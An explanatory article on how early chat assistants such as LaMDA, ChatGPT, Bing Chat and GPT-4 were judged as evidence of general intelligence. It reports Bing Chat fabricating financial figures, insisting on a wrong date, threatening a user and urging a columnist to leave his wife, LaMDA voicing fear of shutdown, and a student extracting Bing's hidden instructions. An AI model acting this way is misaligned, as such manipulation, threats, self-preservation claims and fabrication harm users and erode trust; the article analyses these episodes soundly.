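# Early chat assistants and general intelligence: judging progress toward AGI from conversation

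## What the early chat assistants were, and what "general intelligence" means

A chat assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to answer users in dialogue and released to the public. The American company OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, and Microsoft, Google and Anthropic launched rivals within four months. Anyone with an account could ask in ordinary language for a sonnet or computer code and get a fluent answer. Many people concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, was near or had already arrived. Many others saw the same programs invent facts and fail at easy puzzles, and concluded that AGI was still far off.

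Both groups drew conclusions about general intelligence from conversation. How well that reasoning works depends on how developers built these systems and on what "general intelligence" means, which is less settled than the term's frequent use suggests.

### How developers made a chat assistant

Most of the computing went into pre-training. Engineers train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could follow. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, this amounts to reducing the sum −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). To produce text, the program draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. OpenAI's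 *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4, the company's strongest model of the period, in this way and lists public internet data and licensed data as the training text. It omits the model's size and nearly everything else about the training.

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The method OpenAI used in that paper to make the earlier model GPT-3 follow instructions became the recipe for ChatGPT.

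The method needed people, in this case about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked answers that the models had produced, between four and nine at a time, and on some 33,000 prompts of this kind the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores translates into a probability:

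P(contractor prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and if one answer leads by two points, it is about 88%. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the version trained by imitation. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

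Tuning greatly changed what the model was like to use. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to answers from the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI (2022) used the same method for ChatGPT, with slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies.

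Judging ability from a chat requires knowing what each stage of training contributed. OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human feedback, so the knowledge needed for those exams came mainly from pre-training. Human feedback mostly made that knowledge easier to access. ChatGPT was built on a model from a series that finished training in early 2022, so much of what astonished people that December had existed for months in a less convenient form. The feedback stage also rewards whatever people rate highly when they read it. In its launch post, OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and conceded that this part of the training had no source of truth to check answers against.

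### What they lacked at launch

Once training ended, the weights stayed fixed. The program computed each reply from the text of the current conversation, up to a maximum length called the context window, so a correction made in one conversation had no effect on the next. OpenAI listed as weaknesses that GPT-4 had a limited context window, did not learn from experience, and had little information about events after September 2021. Use could still shape later models, since Ouyang and colleagues trained on prompts that customers had typed into earlier ones, but this happened only when engineers trained a new version.

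ChatGPT at launch also had no tools and no means of acting. It declined questions about current topics, citing a lack of internet access, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. It could write a program but not run it. Some of its contemporaries did have tools. Google's LaMDA could use a calculator and a translation system, and Microsoft's Bing Chat could search the web.

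These were limits of the products of 2022 and early 2023, and developers have since removed many of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes systems that come with tools, change things in their environment and may call other AI systems. It recommends testing such a system as a whole, because the parts are hard to separate and the bare model would perform differently from what people use. Likewise, a failure by the ChatGPT of December 2022 might have come from the language model or just from the lack of a calculator.

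The main systems appeared in this order:

- May 2021: Google announced LaMDA, a model for open-ended dialogue, and kept it from general release. It became famous in June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that it was sentient.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview".
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, which joined an OpenAI model to its search engine. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was an early GPT-4.
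- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, which paying ChatGPT users could try at once.
- 14 March 2023: Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff had founded, opened its assistant Claude to businesses on request.
- 21 March 2023: Google opened early access to Bard, which at first ran on LaMDA.

### Breadth, level and learning

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s who complained that their field had narrowed to single tasks. Their standard example was Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They wanted a name for the older goal of building a broadly capable machine.

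Definitions have multiplied since, and most combine three ideas with different emphasis. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Level is how well it does them, usually compared with people. Learning efficiency is how little instruction and practice it needs to learn a new task. Burnell and colleagues give the early history. Mark Gubrud, who first used the phrase in 1997, required systems to rival the brain and to be usable almost anywhere an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. His definition emphasizes level and breadth, though he also wanted the systems to acquire knowledge. Shane Legg coined the term independently, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book, whose definition included the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically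 valuable work" and does not explicitly mention learning.

Four familiar cases show how far apart the three can lie.

| | Breadth | Level | Learning a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above any person | None |
| Chess program | Chess | Above the world champion | None outside chess, unless programmers rebuild or retrain it |
| Chat assistant of 2023 | Almost anything that fits into text | Very uneven, from expert to poor | Can pick up a pattern from a few examples, then loses it when the conversation ends |
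| Adult person | Very wide, including physical work | Middling at most things, high at a few | Fast by comparison, and the skill lasts |

A calculator outperforms people at arithmetic but is not generally intelligent, so a high level of performance is not enough for general intelligence. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris (2023) and seven co-authors at Google DeepMind therefore scored performance and generality separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that on this scale the Go-playing program AlphaGo ranks as a "virtuoso" but narrow system, while the general systems of about 2024 reach only "emerging AGI". A system's level also depends on which people it is compared with. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports another group's definition, which uses a well-educated adult, a much higher bar than an unskilled one.

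A chat assistant is harder to judge than the calculator because its abilities are broader. When a person can discuss contract law, write working code and explain photosynthesis, we infer a good general mind. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explained why this inference is sound for people but not for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using a general ability that would also have served for many other skills. A chess program's makers can instead build in the knowledge or supply practically unlimited practice, so the program can become skilled without having much ability to learn. Chollet concluded that skill at a particular task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

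Chollet's argument predates ChatGPT by three years but applies directly to it. LaMDA's training text ran to about 1.56 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep nearly 12,000 years to read. An answer on contract law that shows years of understanding in a student might show something closer to recall in a model trained on that much text. It might also show more than recall, but a reader can't tell which from the answer alone.

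One reply is that people do not start from nothing either, since evolution equips the brain with a good deal before birth. A fair measure of efficiency has to count that inheritance as well as experience, as Chollet's does. Another reply is that an employer who needs contracts reviewed may not care how much text the reviewer consumed. Chollet grants that performance is the right measure when nobody wants the system to do more than the task as first specified. But few jobs stay that way for long, and when rules change or unusual cases turn up, the ability to learn matters to the employer too. Burnell and colleagues take a workable middle course, treating a system's inner mechanism as irrelevant but including learning among the ten abilities that a tester has to examine.

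Some psychologists, such as Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, reject the idea of general intelligence. She told Scientific American that it does not exist in machines or in people, because different abilities suit different problems and can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. If she is right, AGI is not a single quantity, and a claim about it has to be split into claims about particular abilities. It would still be worth measuring breadth, level and learning separately.

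### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument over ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023 mixed up three questions: whether the system showed any sign of general intelligence, whether it was AGI, and whether it showed that AGI was near. People with different questions in mind cited the same transcripts as evidence.

By a modest standard, a system shows a sign of general intelligence if it does reasonably well on varied tasks that it wasn't individually trained for. In 2023, a group at Microsoft said that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, and by this standard that seems right. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on professional and academic exams without training it specifically for them, and it did well on most.

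The definition of AGI asks for most or all cognitive tasks, so a long list of successes does not show that a system is AGI if it still has serious failures. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one of their ten abilities will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. At its release, GPT-4 retained nothing it encountered in use, which is a significant weakness in learning by any ordinary standard. On the Google DeepMind scale, ChatGPT counts as "emerging AGI", which requires only that it equal or slightly exceed an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. That grade can hide serious weaknesses, so it can mislead people even when it is quoted accurately.

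To say that AGI is near is to make a prediction. Its accuracy depends on what is missing, how fast the gaps are closing, and above all whether the methods that have worked so far will also supply the rest. No transcript contains that information. The signs visible in March 2023 were compatible with AGI arriving in three years or in thirty. A firm "no, this is not AGI" also leaves the date open, because a system can fall well short of AGI even when the remaining work will not take long. Researchers have misjudged this before. According to Scientific American, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected in 1970 that machines that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" would arrive soon.

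People mostly used informal tests and benchmarks as evidence on these questions. An informal test is one or more prompts that one person chooses to find out whether a system can do something. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers give to many systems in the same way. One good informal test can reveal an unexpected sign of general ability, but finding the gaps in a system's abilities takes a much wider search, including tasks that an informal tester would never think to try.

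## What the early assistants showed, and how it was read

Much of the public argument about these systems drew on a small set of conversations. A Google engineer published an interview with LaMDA, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT on social media, journalists had alarming exchanges with Bing Chat, and researchers at Microsoft wrote a long report on what GPT-4 could do. People shared the replies more widely than the prompts, though the prompts often explain much of what the systems said.

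### LaMDA and the claim of sentience

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. In March 2022 he and an unnamed collaborator interviewed it to persuade their colleagues. He compiled the exchanges in an internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), which reached the press that June.

Early in the conversation, Lemoine wrote that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. The reply began "Absolutely" and included a claim that LaMDA was a person. The answer to a question about what gave it joy mentioned spending time with friends and family. Other replies described daily meditation and a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death".

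These answers are less surprising given the questions. A model that has learned to continue dialogue plausibly will tend to accept a question's assumptions, and here the question assumed that LaMDA was sentient. Some of the answers can't have been true. LaMDA had no family, and it had no idle hours in which to meditate, because the program ran only when it had a reply to compute. Lemoine himself asked why LaMDA described events that he knew had never happened, such as being in a classroom, and it replied that it was trying to empathize. When he asked how he could tell that it actually felt what it described, it replied that its code contained variables that kept track of its emotions. Lemoine answered that this was not that easy to check, because nobody knew how to find feelings among billions of weights. If LaMDA could produce a false memory of a classroom, its account of a fear of death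 might also be false, and asking it more questions could not settle whether it was.

LaMDA's use of language in the interview was impressive for its time. When Lemoine quoted a Zen koan about a broken mirror, LaMDA interpreted the broken mirror to mean that a person cannot unlearn enlightenment. It also composed an animal fable with a moral. The dispute over sentience drew attention away from this more modest evidence of what the system could do.

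Lemoine explained in a note on method that he and the collaborator had assembled the interview from nine conversations, four from 28 March and five from 30 March. They shortened the text to make it enjoyable to read, reordered some exchanges and cut tangents they thought irrelevant to the question of sentience. They also reworded some of their own prompts and marked where they had done so. They kept LaMDA's replies verbatim but sometimes joined several replies to prompts like "continue" into one. Lemoine's shorter note for the public version mentions the merging and the edited prompts but not the reordering or the joined replies. The internal document linked to the raw transcripts, so colleagues at Google could check the editing.

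Lemoine and his collaborator had found that LaMDA produced different personas, whose properties could vary from one conversation to the next, and they thought this might be among the most important things they had learned. The most significant effect of merging the conversations into one interview is that it hides this variation. A reader meets one character with consistent wishes and fears, and that consistency is much of what makes the character seem like a person.

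Google put Lemoine on leave and later dismissed him. According to Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*, Google said its staff had reviewed his claims and found that the evidence did not support them. A spokesman added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that he knew of nobody else who had reached the same conclusion. Lemoine's reading was therefore unusual among people who had used the system, though that doesn't settle whether LaMDA was sentient.

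### ChatGPT's first weeks

Far more people judged ChatGPT, and most of them cared about what it could do rather than whether it had feelings. They posted its poems, essays and programs, and soon its mistakes too. In *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*, Borji (2023) gathered such mistakes, mostly from Twitter, and sorted them into eleven categories, among them reasoning, arithmetic, factual errors, coding and bias. He wanted to provide a baseline for measuring later chatbots.

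A schoolchild could catch many of the errors. ChatGPT answered that 103 was not prime because 3 and 101 both divide it. One user wrote that when he was 6 his sister was half his age, and asked how old she was now that he was 70. ChatGPT answered 73 instead of 67. It placed the letter "o" in the word "strengths", which has none. It answered no when asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, then in the next sentence gave densities of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn.

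The most informative entries are pairs of similar puzzles. Borji told ChatGPT that Mr. Smith has four daughters, each of whom has a brother, and asked how many children he has. ChatGPT correctly answered 5. Borji then wrote that his own dad has four sons, each of whom has a sister, and ChatGPT answered 8. The two puzzles have the same structure, so a system that had worked out the first should have solved the second. Borji took the difference as a sign that ChatGPT relied on memorized wording.

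Borji tried something similar with code. He took a puzzle from Advent of Code, a yearly set of programming exercises, and altered it so that ChatGPT would be less likely to have seen it. ChatGPT's program ran without errors and gave the right result. When he asked for the product of certain numbers instead of the sum asked for in the original exercise, two attempts failed. He also asked ChatGPT to print a grid of numbers in a spiral from the centre outwards, the reverse of a common exercise. He could find no example of this task online, and ChatGPT failed ten times in a row, even though he supplied a worked example in five of the attempts.

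Results like these suggest a system that did well on problems close to its training data and badly on problems only slightly further from it. They are still weak evidence, because ChatGPT's answers to the same question could vary. Borji reported that when he repeatedly asked how many sons the prophet Muhammad had, the answers ranged from two to four. Each version of the Smith puzzle was tried only once, so some of the difference between the results could be luck.

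The archive has other weaknesses as a measure of ability. It lists failures without counting successes, so it can show that ChatGPT made a kind of mistake but not how often. Some entries are open to dispute. When asked how many birds are left on a branch after someone shoots one of five, ChatGPT answered four, and the archive counts this as a failure because the other birds would fly away. The archive also counts an essay on a newly discovered blue wolf as invention, although the user had asked for exactly that.

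People could post only the errors they noticed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure "invisible" when the answer is wrong or inadequate but the user does not react, and may even thank the assistant. Users who knew that 103 is prime could laugh at ChatGPT's answer, but others would have remembered the same exchange as a success. Collections of screenshots therefore make easily noticed failures look more common than they were, and satisfied users reported some wrong answers as right.

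Borji concluded that ChatGPT lacked a "world model", a full understanding of the physical and social world and of how things in it are connected. His archive of wrong answers is compatible with that conclusion but can't establish it, because it doesn't show what caused them. A wrong product of six numbers, for instance, could result from ChatGPT having no calculator and having to generate the answer token by token. ChatGPT was also changing while he wrote. An early version could not say what was too small in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small", but the version of 30 January 2023 could. Borji left open whether such systems would reach human-level intelligence.

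### Bing Chat's long conversations

Microsoft's chatbot failed more dramatically. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, collected the episodes of its first week, starting with the launch demonstration, in which Bing Chat compared the finances of two clothing companies, Gap and Lululemon, and made up many of the figures. It gave Lululemon's earnings as $1.65 a share, when the true figure was $2.00. Microsoft presented the comparison publicly without anyone noticing the errors, which makes it a good example of an invisible failure. Critics found checking hard too. Willison repeated a complaint that Bing had invented a cord for a cordless vacuum cleaner, then apologized because a version with a cord existed.

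A few days later a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing Chat answered that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022, but it also correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing Chat still said the film was not out, now claiming that it was February 2022 and that the user's phone might have a virus. It ended the exchange by telling the user "You have not been a good user" and demanding an apology.

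Another user asked Bing Chat to recall their previous conversation. It said it could, then produced a blank space. After some prompting about how this felt, it wrote a long lament about lost memories. Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had published Bing Chat's hidden instructions, asked for its honest opinion of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing Chat searched the web, found his posts about the instructions, and replied that its rules mattered more but that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". The threat startled people who had not seen that von Hagen's question had asked it to choose between protecting its rules and not harming him.

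The best-known conversation took place on 14 February 2023. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, New York Times columnist Roose (2023) described two hours in which the chatbot, using its internal code name Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper printed the full transcript, including typing errors, so anyone could follow how the conversation reached that point.

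Roose had asked about the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that a person hides. Bing Chat first answered hesitantly, saying it was "just a chat mode", but suggested that its shadow self, if it had one, might be the part that wanted to see images or change its rules. Roose repeated those two wishes and asked Bing Chat to be as unfiltered as possible. Bing Chat began its next reply by asking him to remember that this was "not the real me", then said repeatedly that it wanted to see images, break its rules and be alive. Up to this point, it was playing a part that Roose had asked for. The declaration of love is harder to trace to him. It came about an hour in, and Bing Chat kept returning to it when he tried to change the subject, even after he had asked for and received help with buying a rake.

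Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that the model could lose track of which question it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that it sometimes took on the user's tone. Microsoft soon limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day, noting that only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 messages or more. These explanations fit Roose's conversation well but the *Avatar* exchange less well, because the mistake about the release date came within the user's first two questions.

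Willison suspected instead that Microsoft had relied on written instructions, such as the leaked ones telling Sydney to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", rather than the human feedback that had made ChatGPT comparatively steady. This was a theory, as he had no inside knowledge of how Microsoft had built the product.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab. Yet Fortune (2023) reported that months before, an earlier version of Sydney had told a user in India that he was "irrelevant and doomed", so the company could have learned of the problem from its own earlier trials. Microsoft also reported that 71% of its testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. This measures satisfaction rather than accuracy, because a tester who didn't look up Lululemon's earnings had no reason to give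 a wrong figure a thumbs down.

People drew different conclusions from these episodes. Roose wrote that he knew Sydney was not sentient, and had rolled his eyes at Lemoine, but still felt that AI "had crossed a threshold". Willison thought the lament about lost memories came from a language model that had absorbed too much bad science fiction. A year later, in *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), he called the episode a first encounter with manipulative AI. The episodes are mixed evidence about general intelligence. Sustaining a character for an hour takes considerable skill with language, but in the *Avatar* exchange the program could not keep two dates in order.

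### The "Sparks" report

Researchers at Microsoft had been testing an early version of GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat, since 2022. By March 2023, Bing Chat's replies to the public had included insults for a month. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published that March by Sébastien Bubeck and 13 co-authors, reported the researchers' findings and argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI.

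"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" used a 1994 definition of intelligence from a statement by 52 psychologists, who described a very general mental ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas, learn quickly and learn from experience. This definition does not require a system to match people at most tasks, but it does include learning from experience, which GPT-4 lacked.

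Bubeck and colleagues preferred their own tasks to benchmarks for two reasons. They did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they had to assume it included every published benchmark or something close to it. They also wanted to examine open-ended work, such as drawing or writing, which has no answer key. They worked much as a psychologist does in an interview, posing an unusual task, looking at the result, and then varying the task to see whether GPT-4 could still do it.

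The task that became famous was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes pictures through commands for lines and shapes at given coordinates. As far as the researchers knew, the version of GPT-4 they tested had learned from text alone. Its code produced a crude animal with a recognizable body, legs, head and horn. A follow-up test gave some evidence against the possibility that GPT-4 may have copied the code from somewhere. The researchers altered the code, removed the part that drew the horn, and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It added one in the right place on the head. This required identifying which shapes formed the head, which is hard to explain as recall of a finished drawing.

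In another test, the Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. The New York Times reported that the ingenuity of the reply startled them. According to the copy of the report in Khaleej Times, GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three spaced rows, resting the laptop on top of them, and finishing with the bottle and the nail. HotHardware's *Microsoft Researchers Claim ChatGPT AI Is Showing Signs Of Human Reasoning* summarized the inference that such an answer requires knowledge of the physical world. The arrangement does rely on the fact that many eggs can share a weight that would crush one. However, a stacking puzzle tests physical knowledge only through description, and GPT-4 could have drawn on written advice about eggs and weight. Nobody could say how much of the answer was new without the training data.

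The report openly described GPT-4's failures, and the most instructive involved planning. The researchers asked for a short poem whose last line reversed the words of the first, with both lines making sense. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and ended with the same words backwards, which made no sense. A person would look for a reversible sentence before writing anything. GPT-4 wrote one token at a time, so the first line was already fixed by the time the constraint mattered.

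GPT-4 failed at arithmetic in a related way. On sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, with all four numbers below ten, it was right only 58% of the time when it had to answer at once. It got such sums right when the researchers had it write out the intermediate steps, which gave it somewhere to keep partial results. So whether GPT-4 could do these sums depended on how someone asked.

Bubeck and colleagues listed other limits, including invented facts, poor judgement about when an answer was likely to be wrong, no long-term memory and an inability to keep learning. They also conceded that their approach was subjective and informal, which some outsiders thought invalidated the paper. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the paper as public relations presented as research. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, did have a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion.

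The most damaging objection was that nobody else could repeat the work. The researchers had used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and other unwanted content. The New York Times noted that outside experts therefore could not verify the claims, and that Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. If a critic gave ChatGPT the unicorn prompt, the result proved nothing about the model in the paper, whether the drawing was better or worse. OpenAI also kept the training data secret, so the researchers could write new tasks but couldn't check whether the data included similar ones. They had avoided standard benchmarks because of the same problem.

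"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" is good evidence that GPT-4 could do some surprising things at least once. But readers cannot tell how many attempts were behind the printed examples, so the paper is poor evidence of how reliably GPT-4 did them. This may be enough to support the claim that GPT-4 showed sparks of AGI, but not the claim that AGI had arrived.

### Three readings of the same evidence

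By the autumn of 2023 people who knew the technology well had looked at much the same material and reached incompatible conclusions.

In October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the boldest claim. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they argued that ChatGPT, Bard, Claude and Meta's model LLaMA had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared the systems to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but was the first that people could program for any purpose. They thought generality set these models apart, and they saw it in the topics the models covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of input they could handle, the languages they used, and their "instructability". Their argument depends mostly on instructability. A chess program does what its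 engineers had in mind, but a user could describe to ChatGPT a task that its engineers had never thought of, or give it a few examples, and often get a competent attempt.

Those who claimed the early assistants were general conceded that models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, that passing a bar exam did not make a model a lawyer, and that fluent text could create a false impression of intelligence. They also wanted to set consciousness aside, because nobody could verify it and a model's answers about it depended on its tuning, as the LaMDA interview illustrates. They thought none of this undermined the claim of generality.

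The weak point in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument is the word "competently". They wrote that the models performed competently at nearly any information task that people can do, that fits into language and that someone can score. Deciding whether 103 is prime and multiplying six numbers are both such tasks. The models failed without warning at things that most adults find easy, which weakens the reply that people also make mistakes in mental arithmetic. The essay also recommends a scorecard with many dimensions over a single yes or no, which is hard to reconcile with its title. In effect, they were proposing that breadth and the ability to take instructions should be enough for AGI, even where performance was poor.

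A second group accepted that the assistants were useful but thought the same approach would not lead to AGI. Ben Goertzel, who had helped popularize the term, reviewed the systems of mid-2023 in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He traced many of their practical weaknesses to their basic design and argued that improving such models step by step was not a viable route to human-level AGI, although they might serve as parts of a larger system. Pei Wang of Temple University had long defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that standard, a model whose weights stay fixed after training lacks the central feature of intelligence, however much it learned in training. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, held that a robust system needs machinery for manipulating symbols by explicit rules, as ordinary computer programs do.

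Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued, against Marcus, that a neural network can learn symbolic representations by itself and can in principle approximate any function that a computer can compute. They asked critics to say whether an objection was prescriptive (an intelligent system must have a certain design) or empirical (a certain design will not work). They rejected prescriptive objections and thought that passing a good test would refute an empirical one. The distinction is useful, but their point about approximation does not show that training on text will find a network that computes a given function. Nor does it answer Goertzel's argument, which was about what is practical with the computing power available.

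Later developments have given each side some support. Developers kept the large neural network at the centre, against the sceptics' advice. They also trained it to work through problems at length and connected it to search engines and programs that execute code. A program that executes code manipulates symbols by explicit rules, so Marcus can cite it as support for his view, while his opponents can reply that the network learned to write the code.

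The third reading was that the assistants imitated language without understanding it. Two years earlier, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins pieces of text by how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers supply most of the coherence they find in the text. When the LaMDA affair broke, Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell wrote that it justified their earlier concern about "the seductiveness of bots that simulate human consciousness", as quoted in ZDNet's *Sentient?*. The linguist Noam Chomsky went further and predicted that these programs' differences from human reasoning left them with "ineradicable defects".

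Imitation explains the LaMDA and Sydney transcripts better than either of the other readings. In both, the replies followed the direction of the questions and described experiences that the program could not have had. Imitation explains less well how GPT-4 restored the missing horn to a drawing of a unicorn, which required some workable representation of the drawing. Defenders can answthat a workable representation is still not understanding. The disagreement is then about what "understanding" means, which more examples cannot settle, and this may be why researchers were still arguing about it in Nature in 2026. Chomsky's prediction is different because it concerned specific defects, which can disappear, and many of them have.

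### What became of the early successes and failures

Retyping the old prompts is a poor way to check whether assistants have improved. The questions have been public since February 2023, and Borji suggested that developers could use his archive to generate training data, so a correct answer today may come from training on that question. He recognized this problem and recommended keeping test sets unpublished. Tests with new material and changes in the products are better evidence.

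Chat assistants have become much better at searching the web since the *Avatar* exchange. Willison (2025), who had made fun of Bing Chat's mistakes, found GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, "shockingly good at search". This is one experienced user's impression, but his earlier criticism suggests he is not easily impressed. Assistants still invent facts, though less often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, partly blame tests that give credit for a lucky guess but none for admitting ignorance.

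Long conversations remain a weakness, though the failures are less dramatic than Bing Chat's declaration of love. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or piece by piece over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces. The models tended to settle on an answer too early and stick to it, much as Bing Chat had stuck to its claim about a release date.

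| Reported in 2022–23 | Example | Where it stands in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | ChatGPT solved Borji's altered exercise but not a small variation on it | Greatly extended: assistants write, run and correct much longer programs |
| Errors in simple arithmetic | ChatGPT called 103 divisible by 3; GPT-4 often failed short sums when it answered at once | Largely fixed, because assistants work through the steps or run code |
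| Failing a familiar puzzle in new words | Four sons with a sister gave eight children | Reduced; the published wordings no longer tell a tester much |
| Invented facts | Bing Chat's figures for Lululemon | Reduced, especially with web search, but persisting |
| Losing the thread in long conversations | Sydney's declarations to Roose | Reduced in its dramatic form; Laban and colleagues still measured a large loss of performance |
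| No memory between conversations | Bing Chat's blank space where the earlier conversation should have been | Partly fixed: products store notes and past chats, but the model's weights still do not change with use |

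## How casual conversation produces a misleading impression

Most people who formed an opinion of ChatGPT in its first months did so by asking for help with a letter or some homework and reading the replies. Their opinion was a casual impression, meaning a judgement of ability formed from ordinary use, without a plan, a comparison or a record. Judging intelligence from a few replies requires assumptions that usually hold for people, such as that someone who writes well about a subject understands it. These assumptions often fail for chat assistants, and researchers have measured some of the resulting errors.

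### Fluency and the ELIZA effect

Programs gave an impression of understanding long before they could do much. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations like a psychotherapist. The rules he published (Weizenbaum, 1966) are simple enough to apply by hand.

ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords from a small dictionary and, if it found several, used the highest-ranked one. Each keyword had templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for building a reply from the pieces. One template was (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence "It seems that you hate me" fits this template and splits into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), puts the third piece into a stock phrase and gives "What makes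 you think I hate you". ELIZA would have treated any other words in place of "hate" the same way, because nothing in the program represented what hating is.

When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed an empty remark or, under certain conditions, a reply based on something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman mentions at the start that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Much later, while talking about her father, she types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come to the session. "Bullies" was probably not in the program's dictionary, so it fell back on a stored phrase, but the reply reads as if a perceptive therapist had connected two men in her life.

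ELIZA's role as a therapist did much to make it seem intelligent. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA. The knowledge and reasoning they attributed to it were, in Weizenbaum's words, "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

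*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes Weizenbaum's remark that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and some judges in recent Turing tests have made the same mistake. People can also know exactly what a program is and still treat a conversation with it as personal. In a passage from his 1976 book, reproduced on the Eliza Archaeology project's page *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he retold the story for the rest of his life as a warning about the attachments people might form to computers. Her request is only slight evidence that she thought ELIZA understood her, since people also want privacy to write a diary.

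The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies read like a person's. Shrager argues that it is a normal result of how people converse. To hold a conversation, people must constantly work out what others mean from incomplete remarks, and they do the same when the remarks come from a program.

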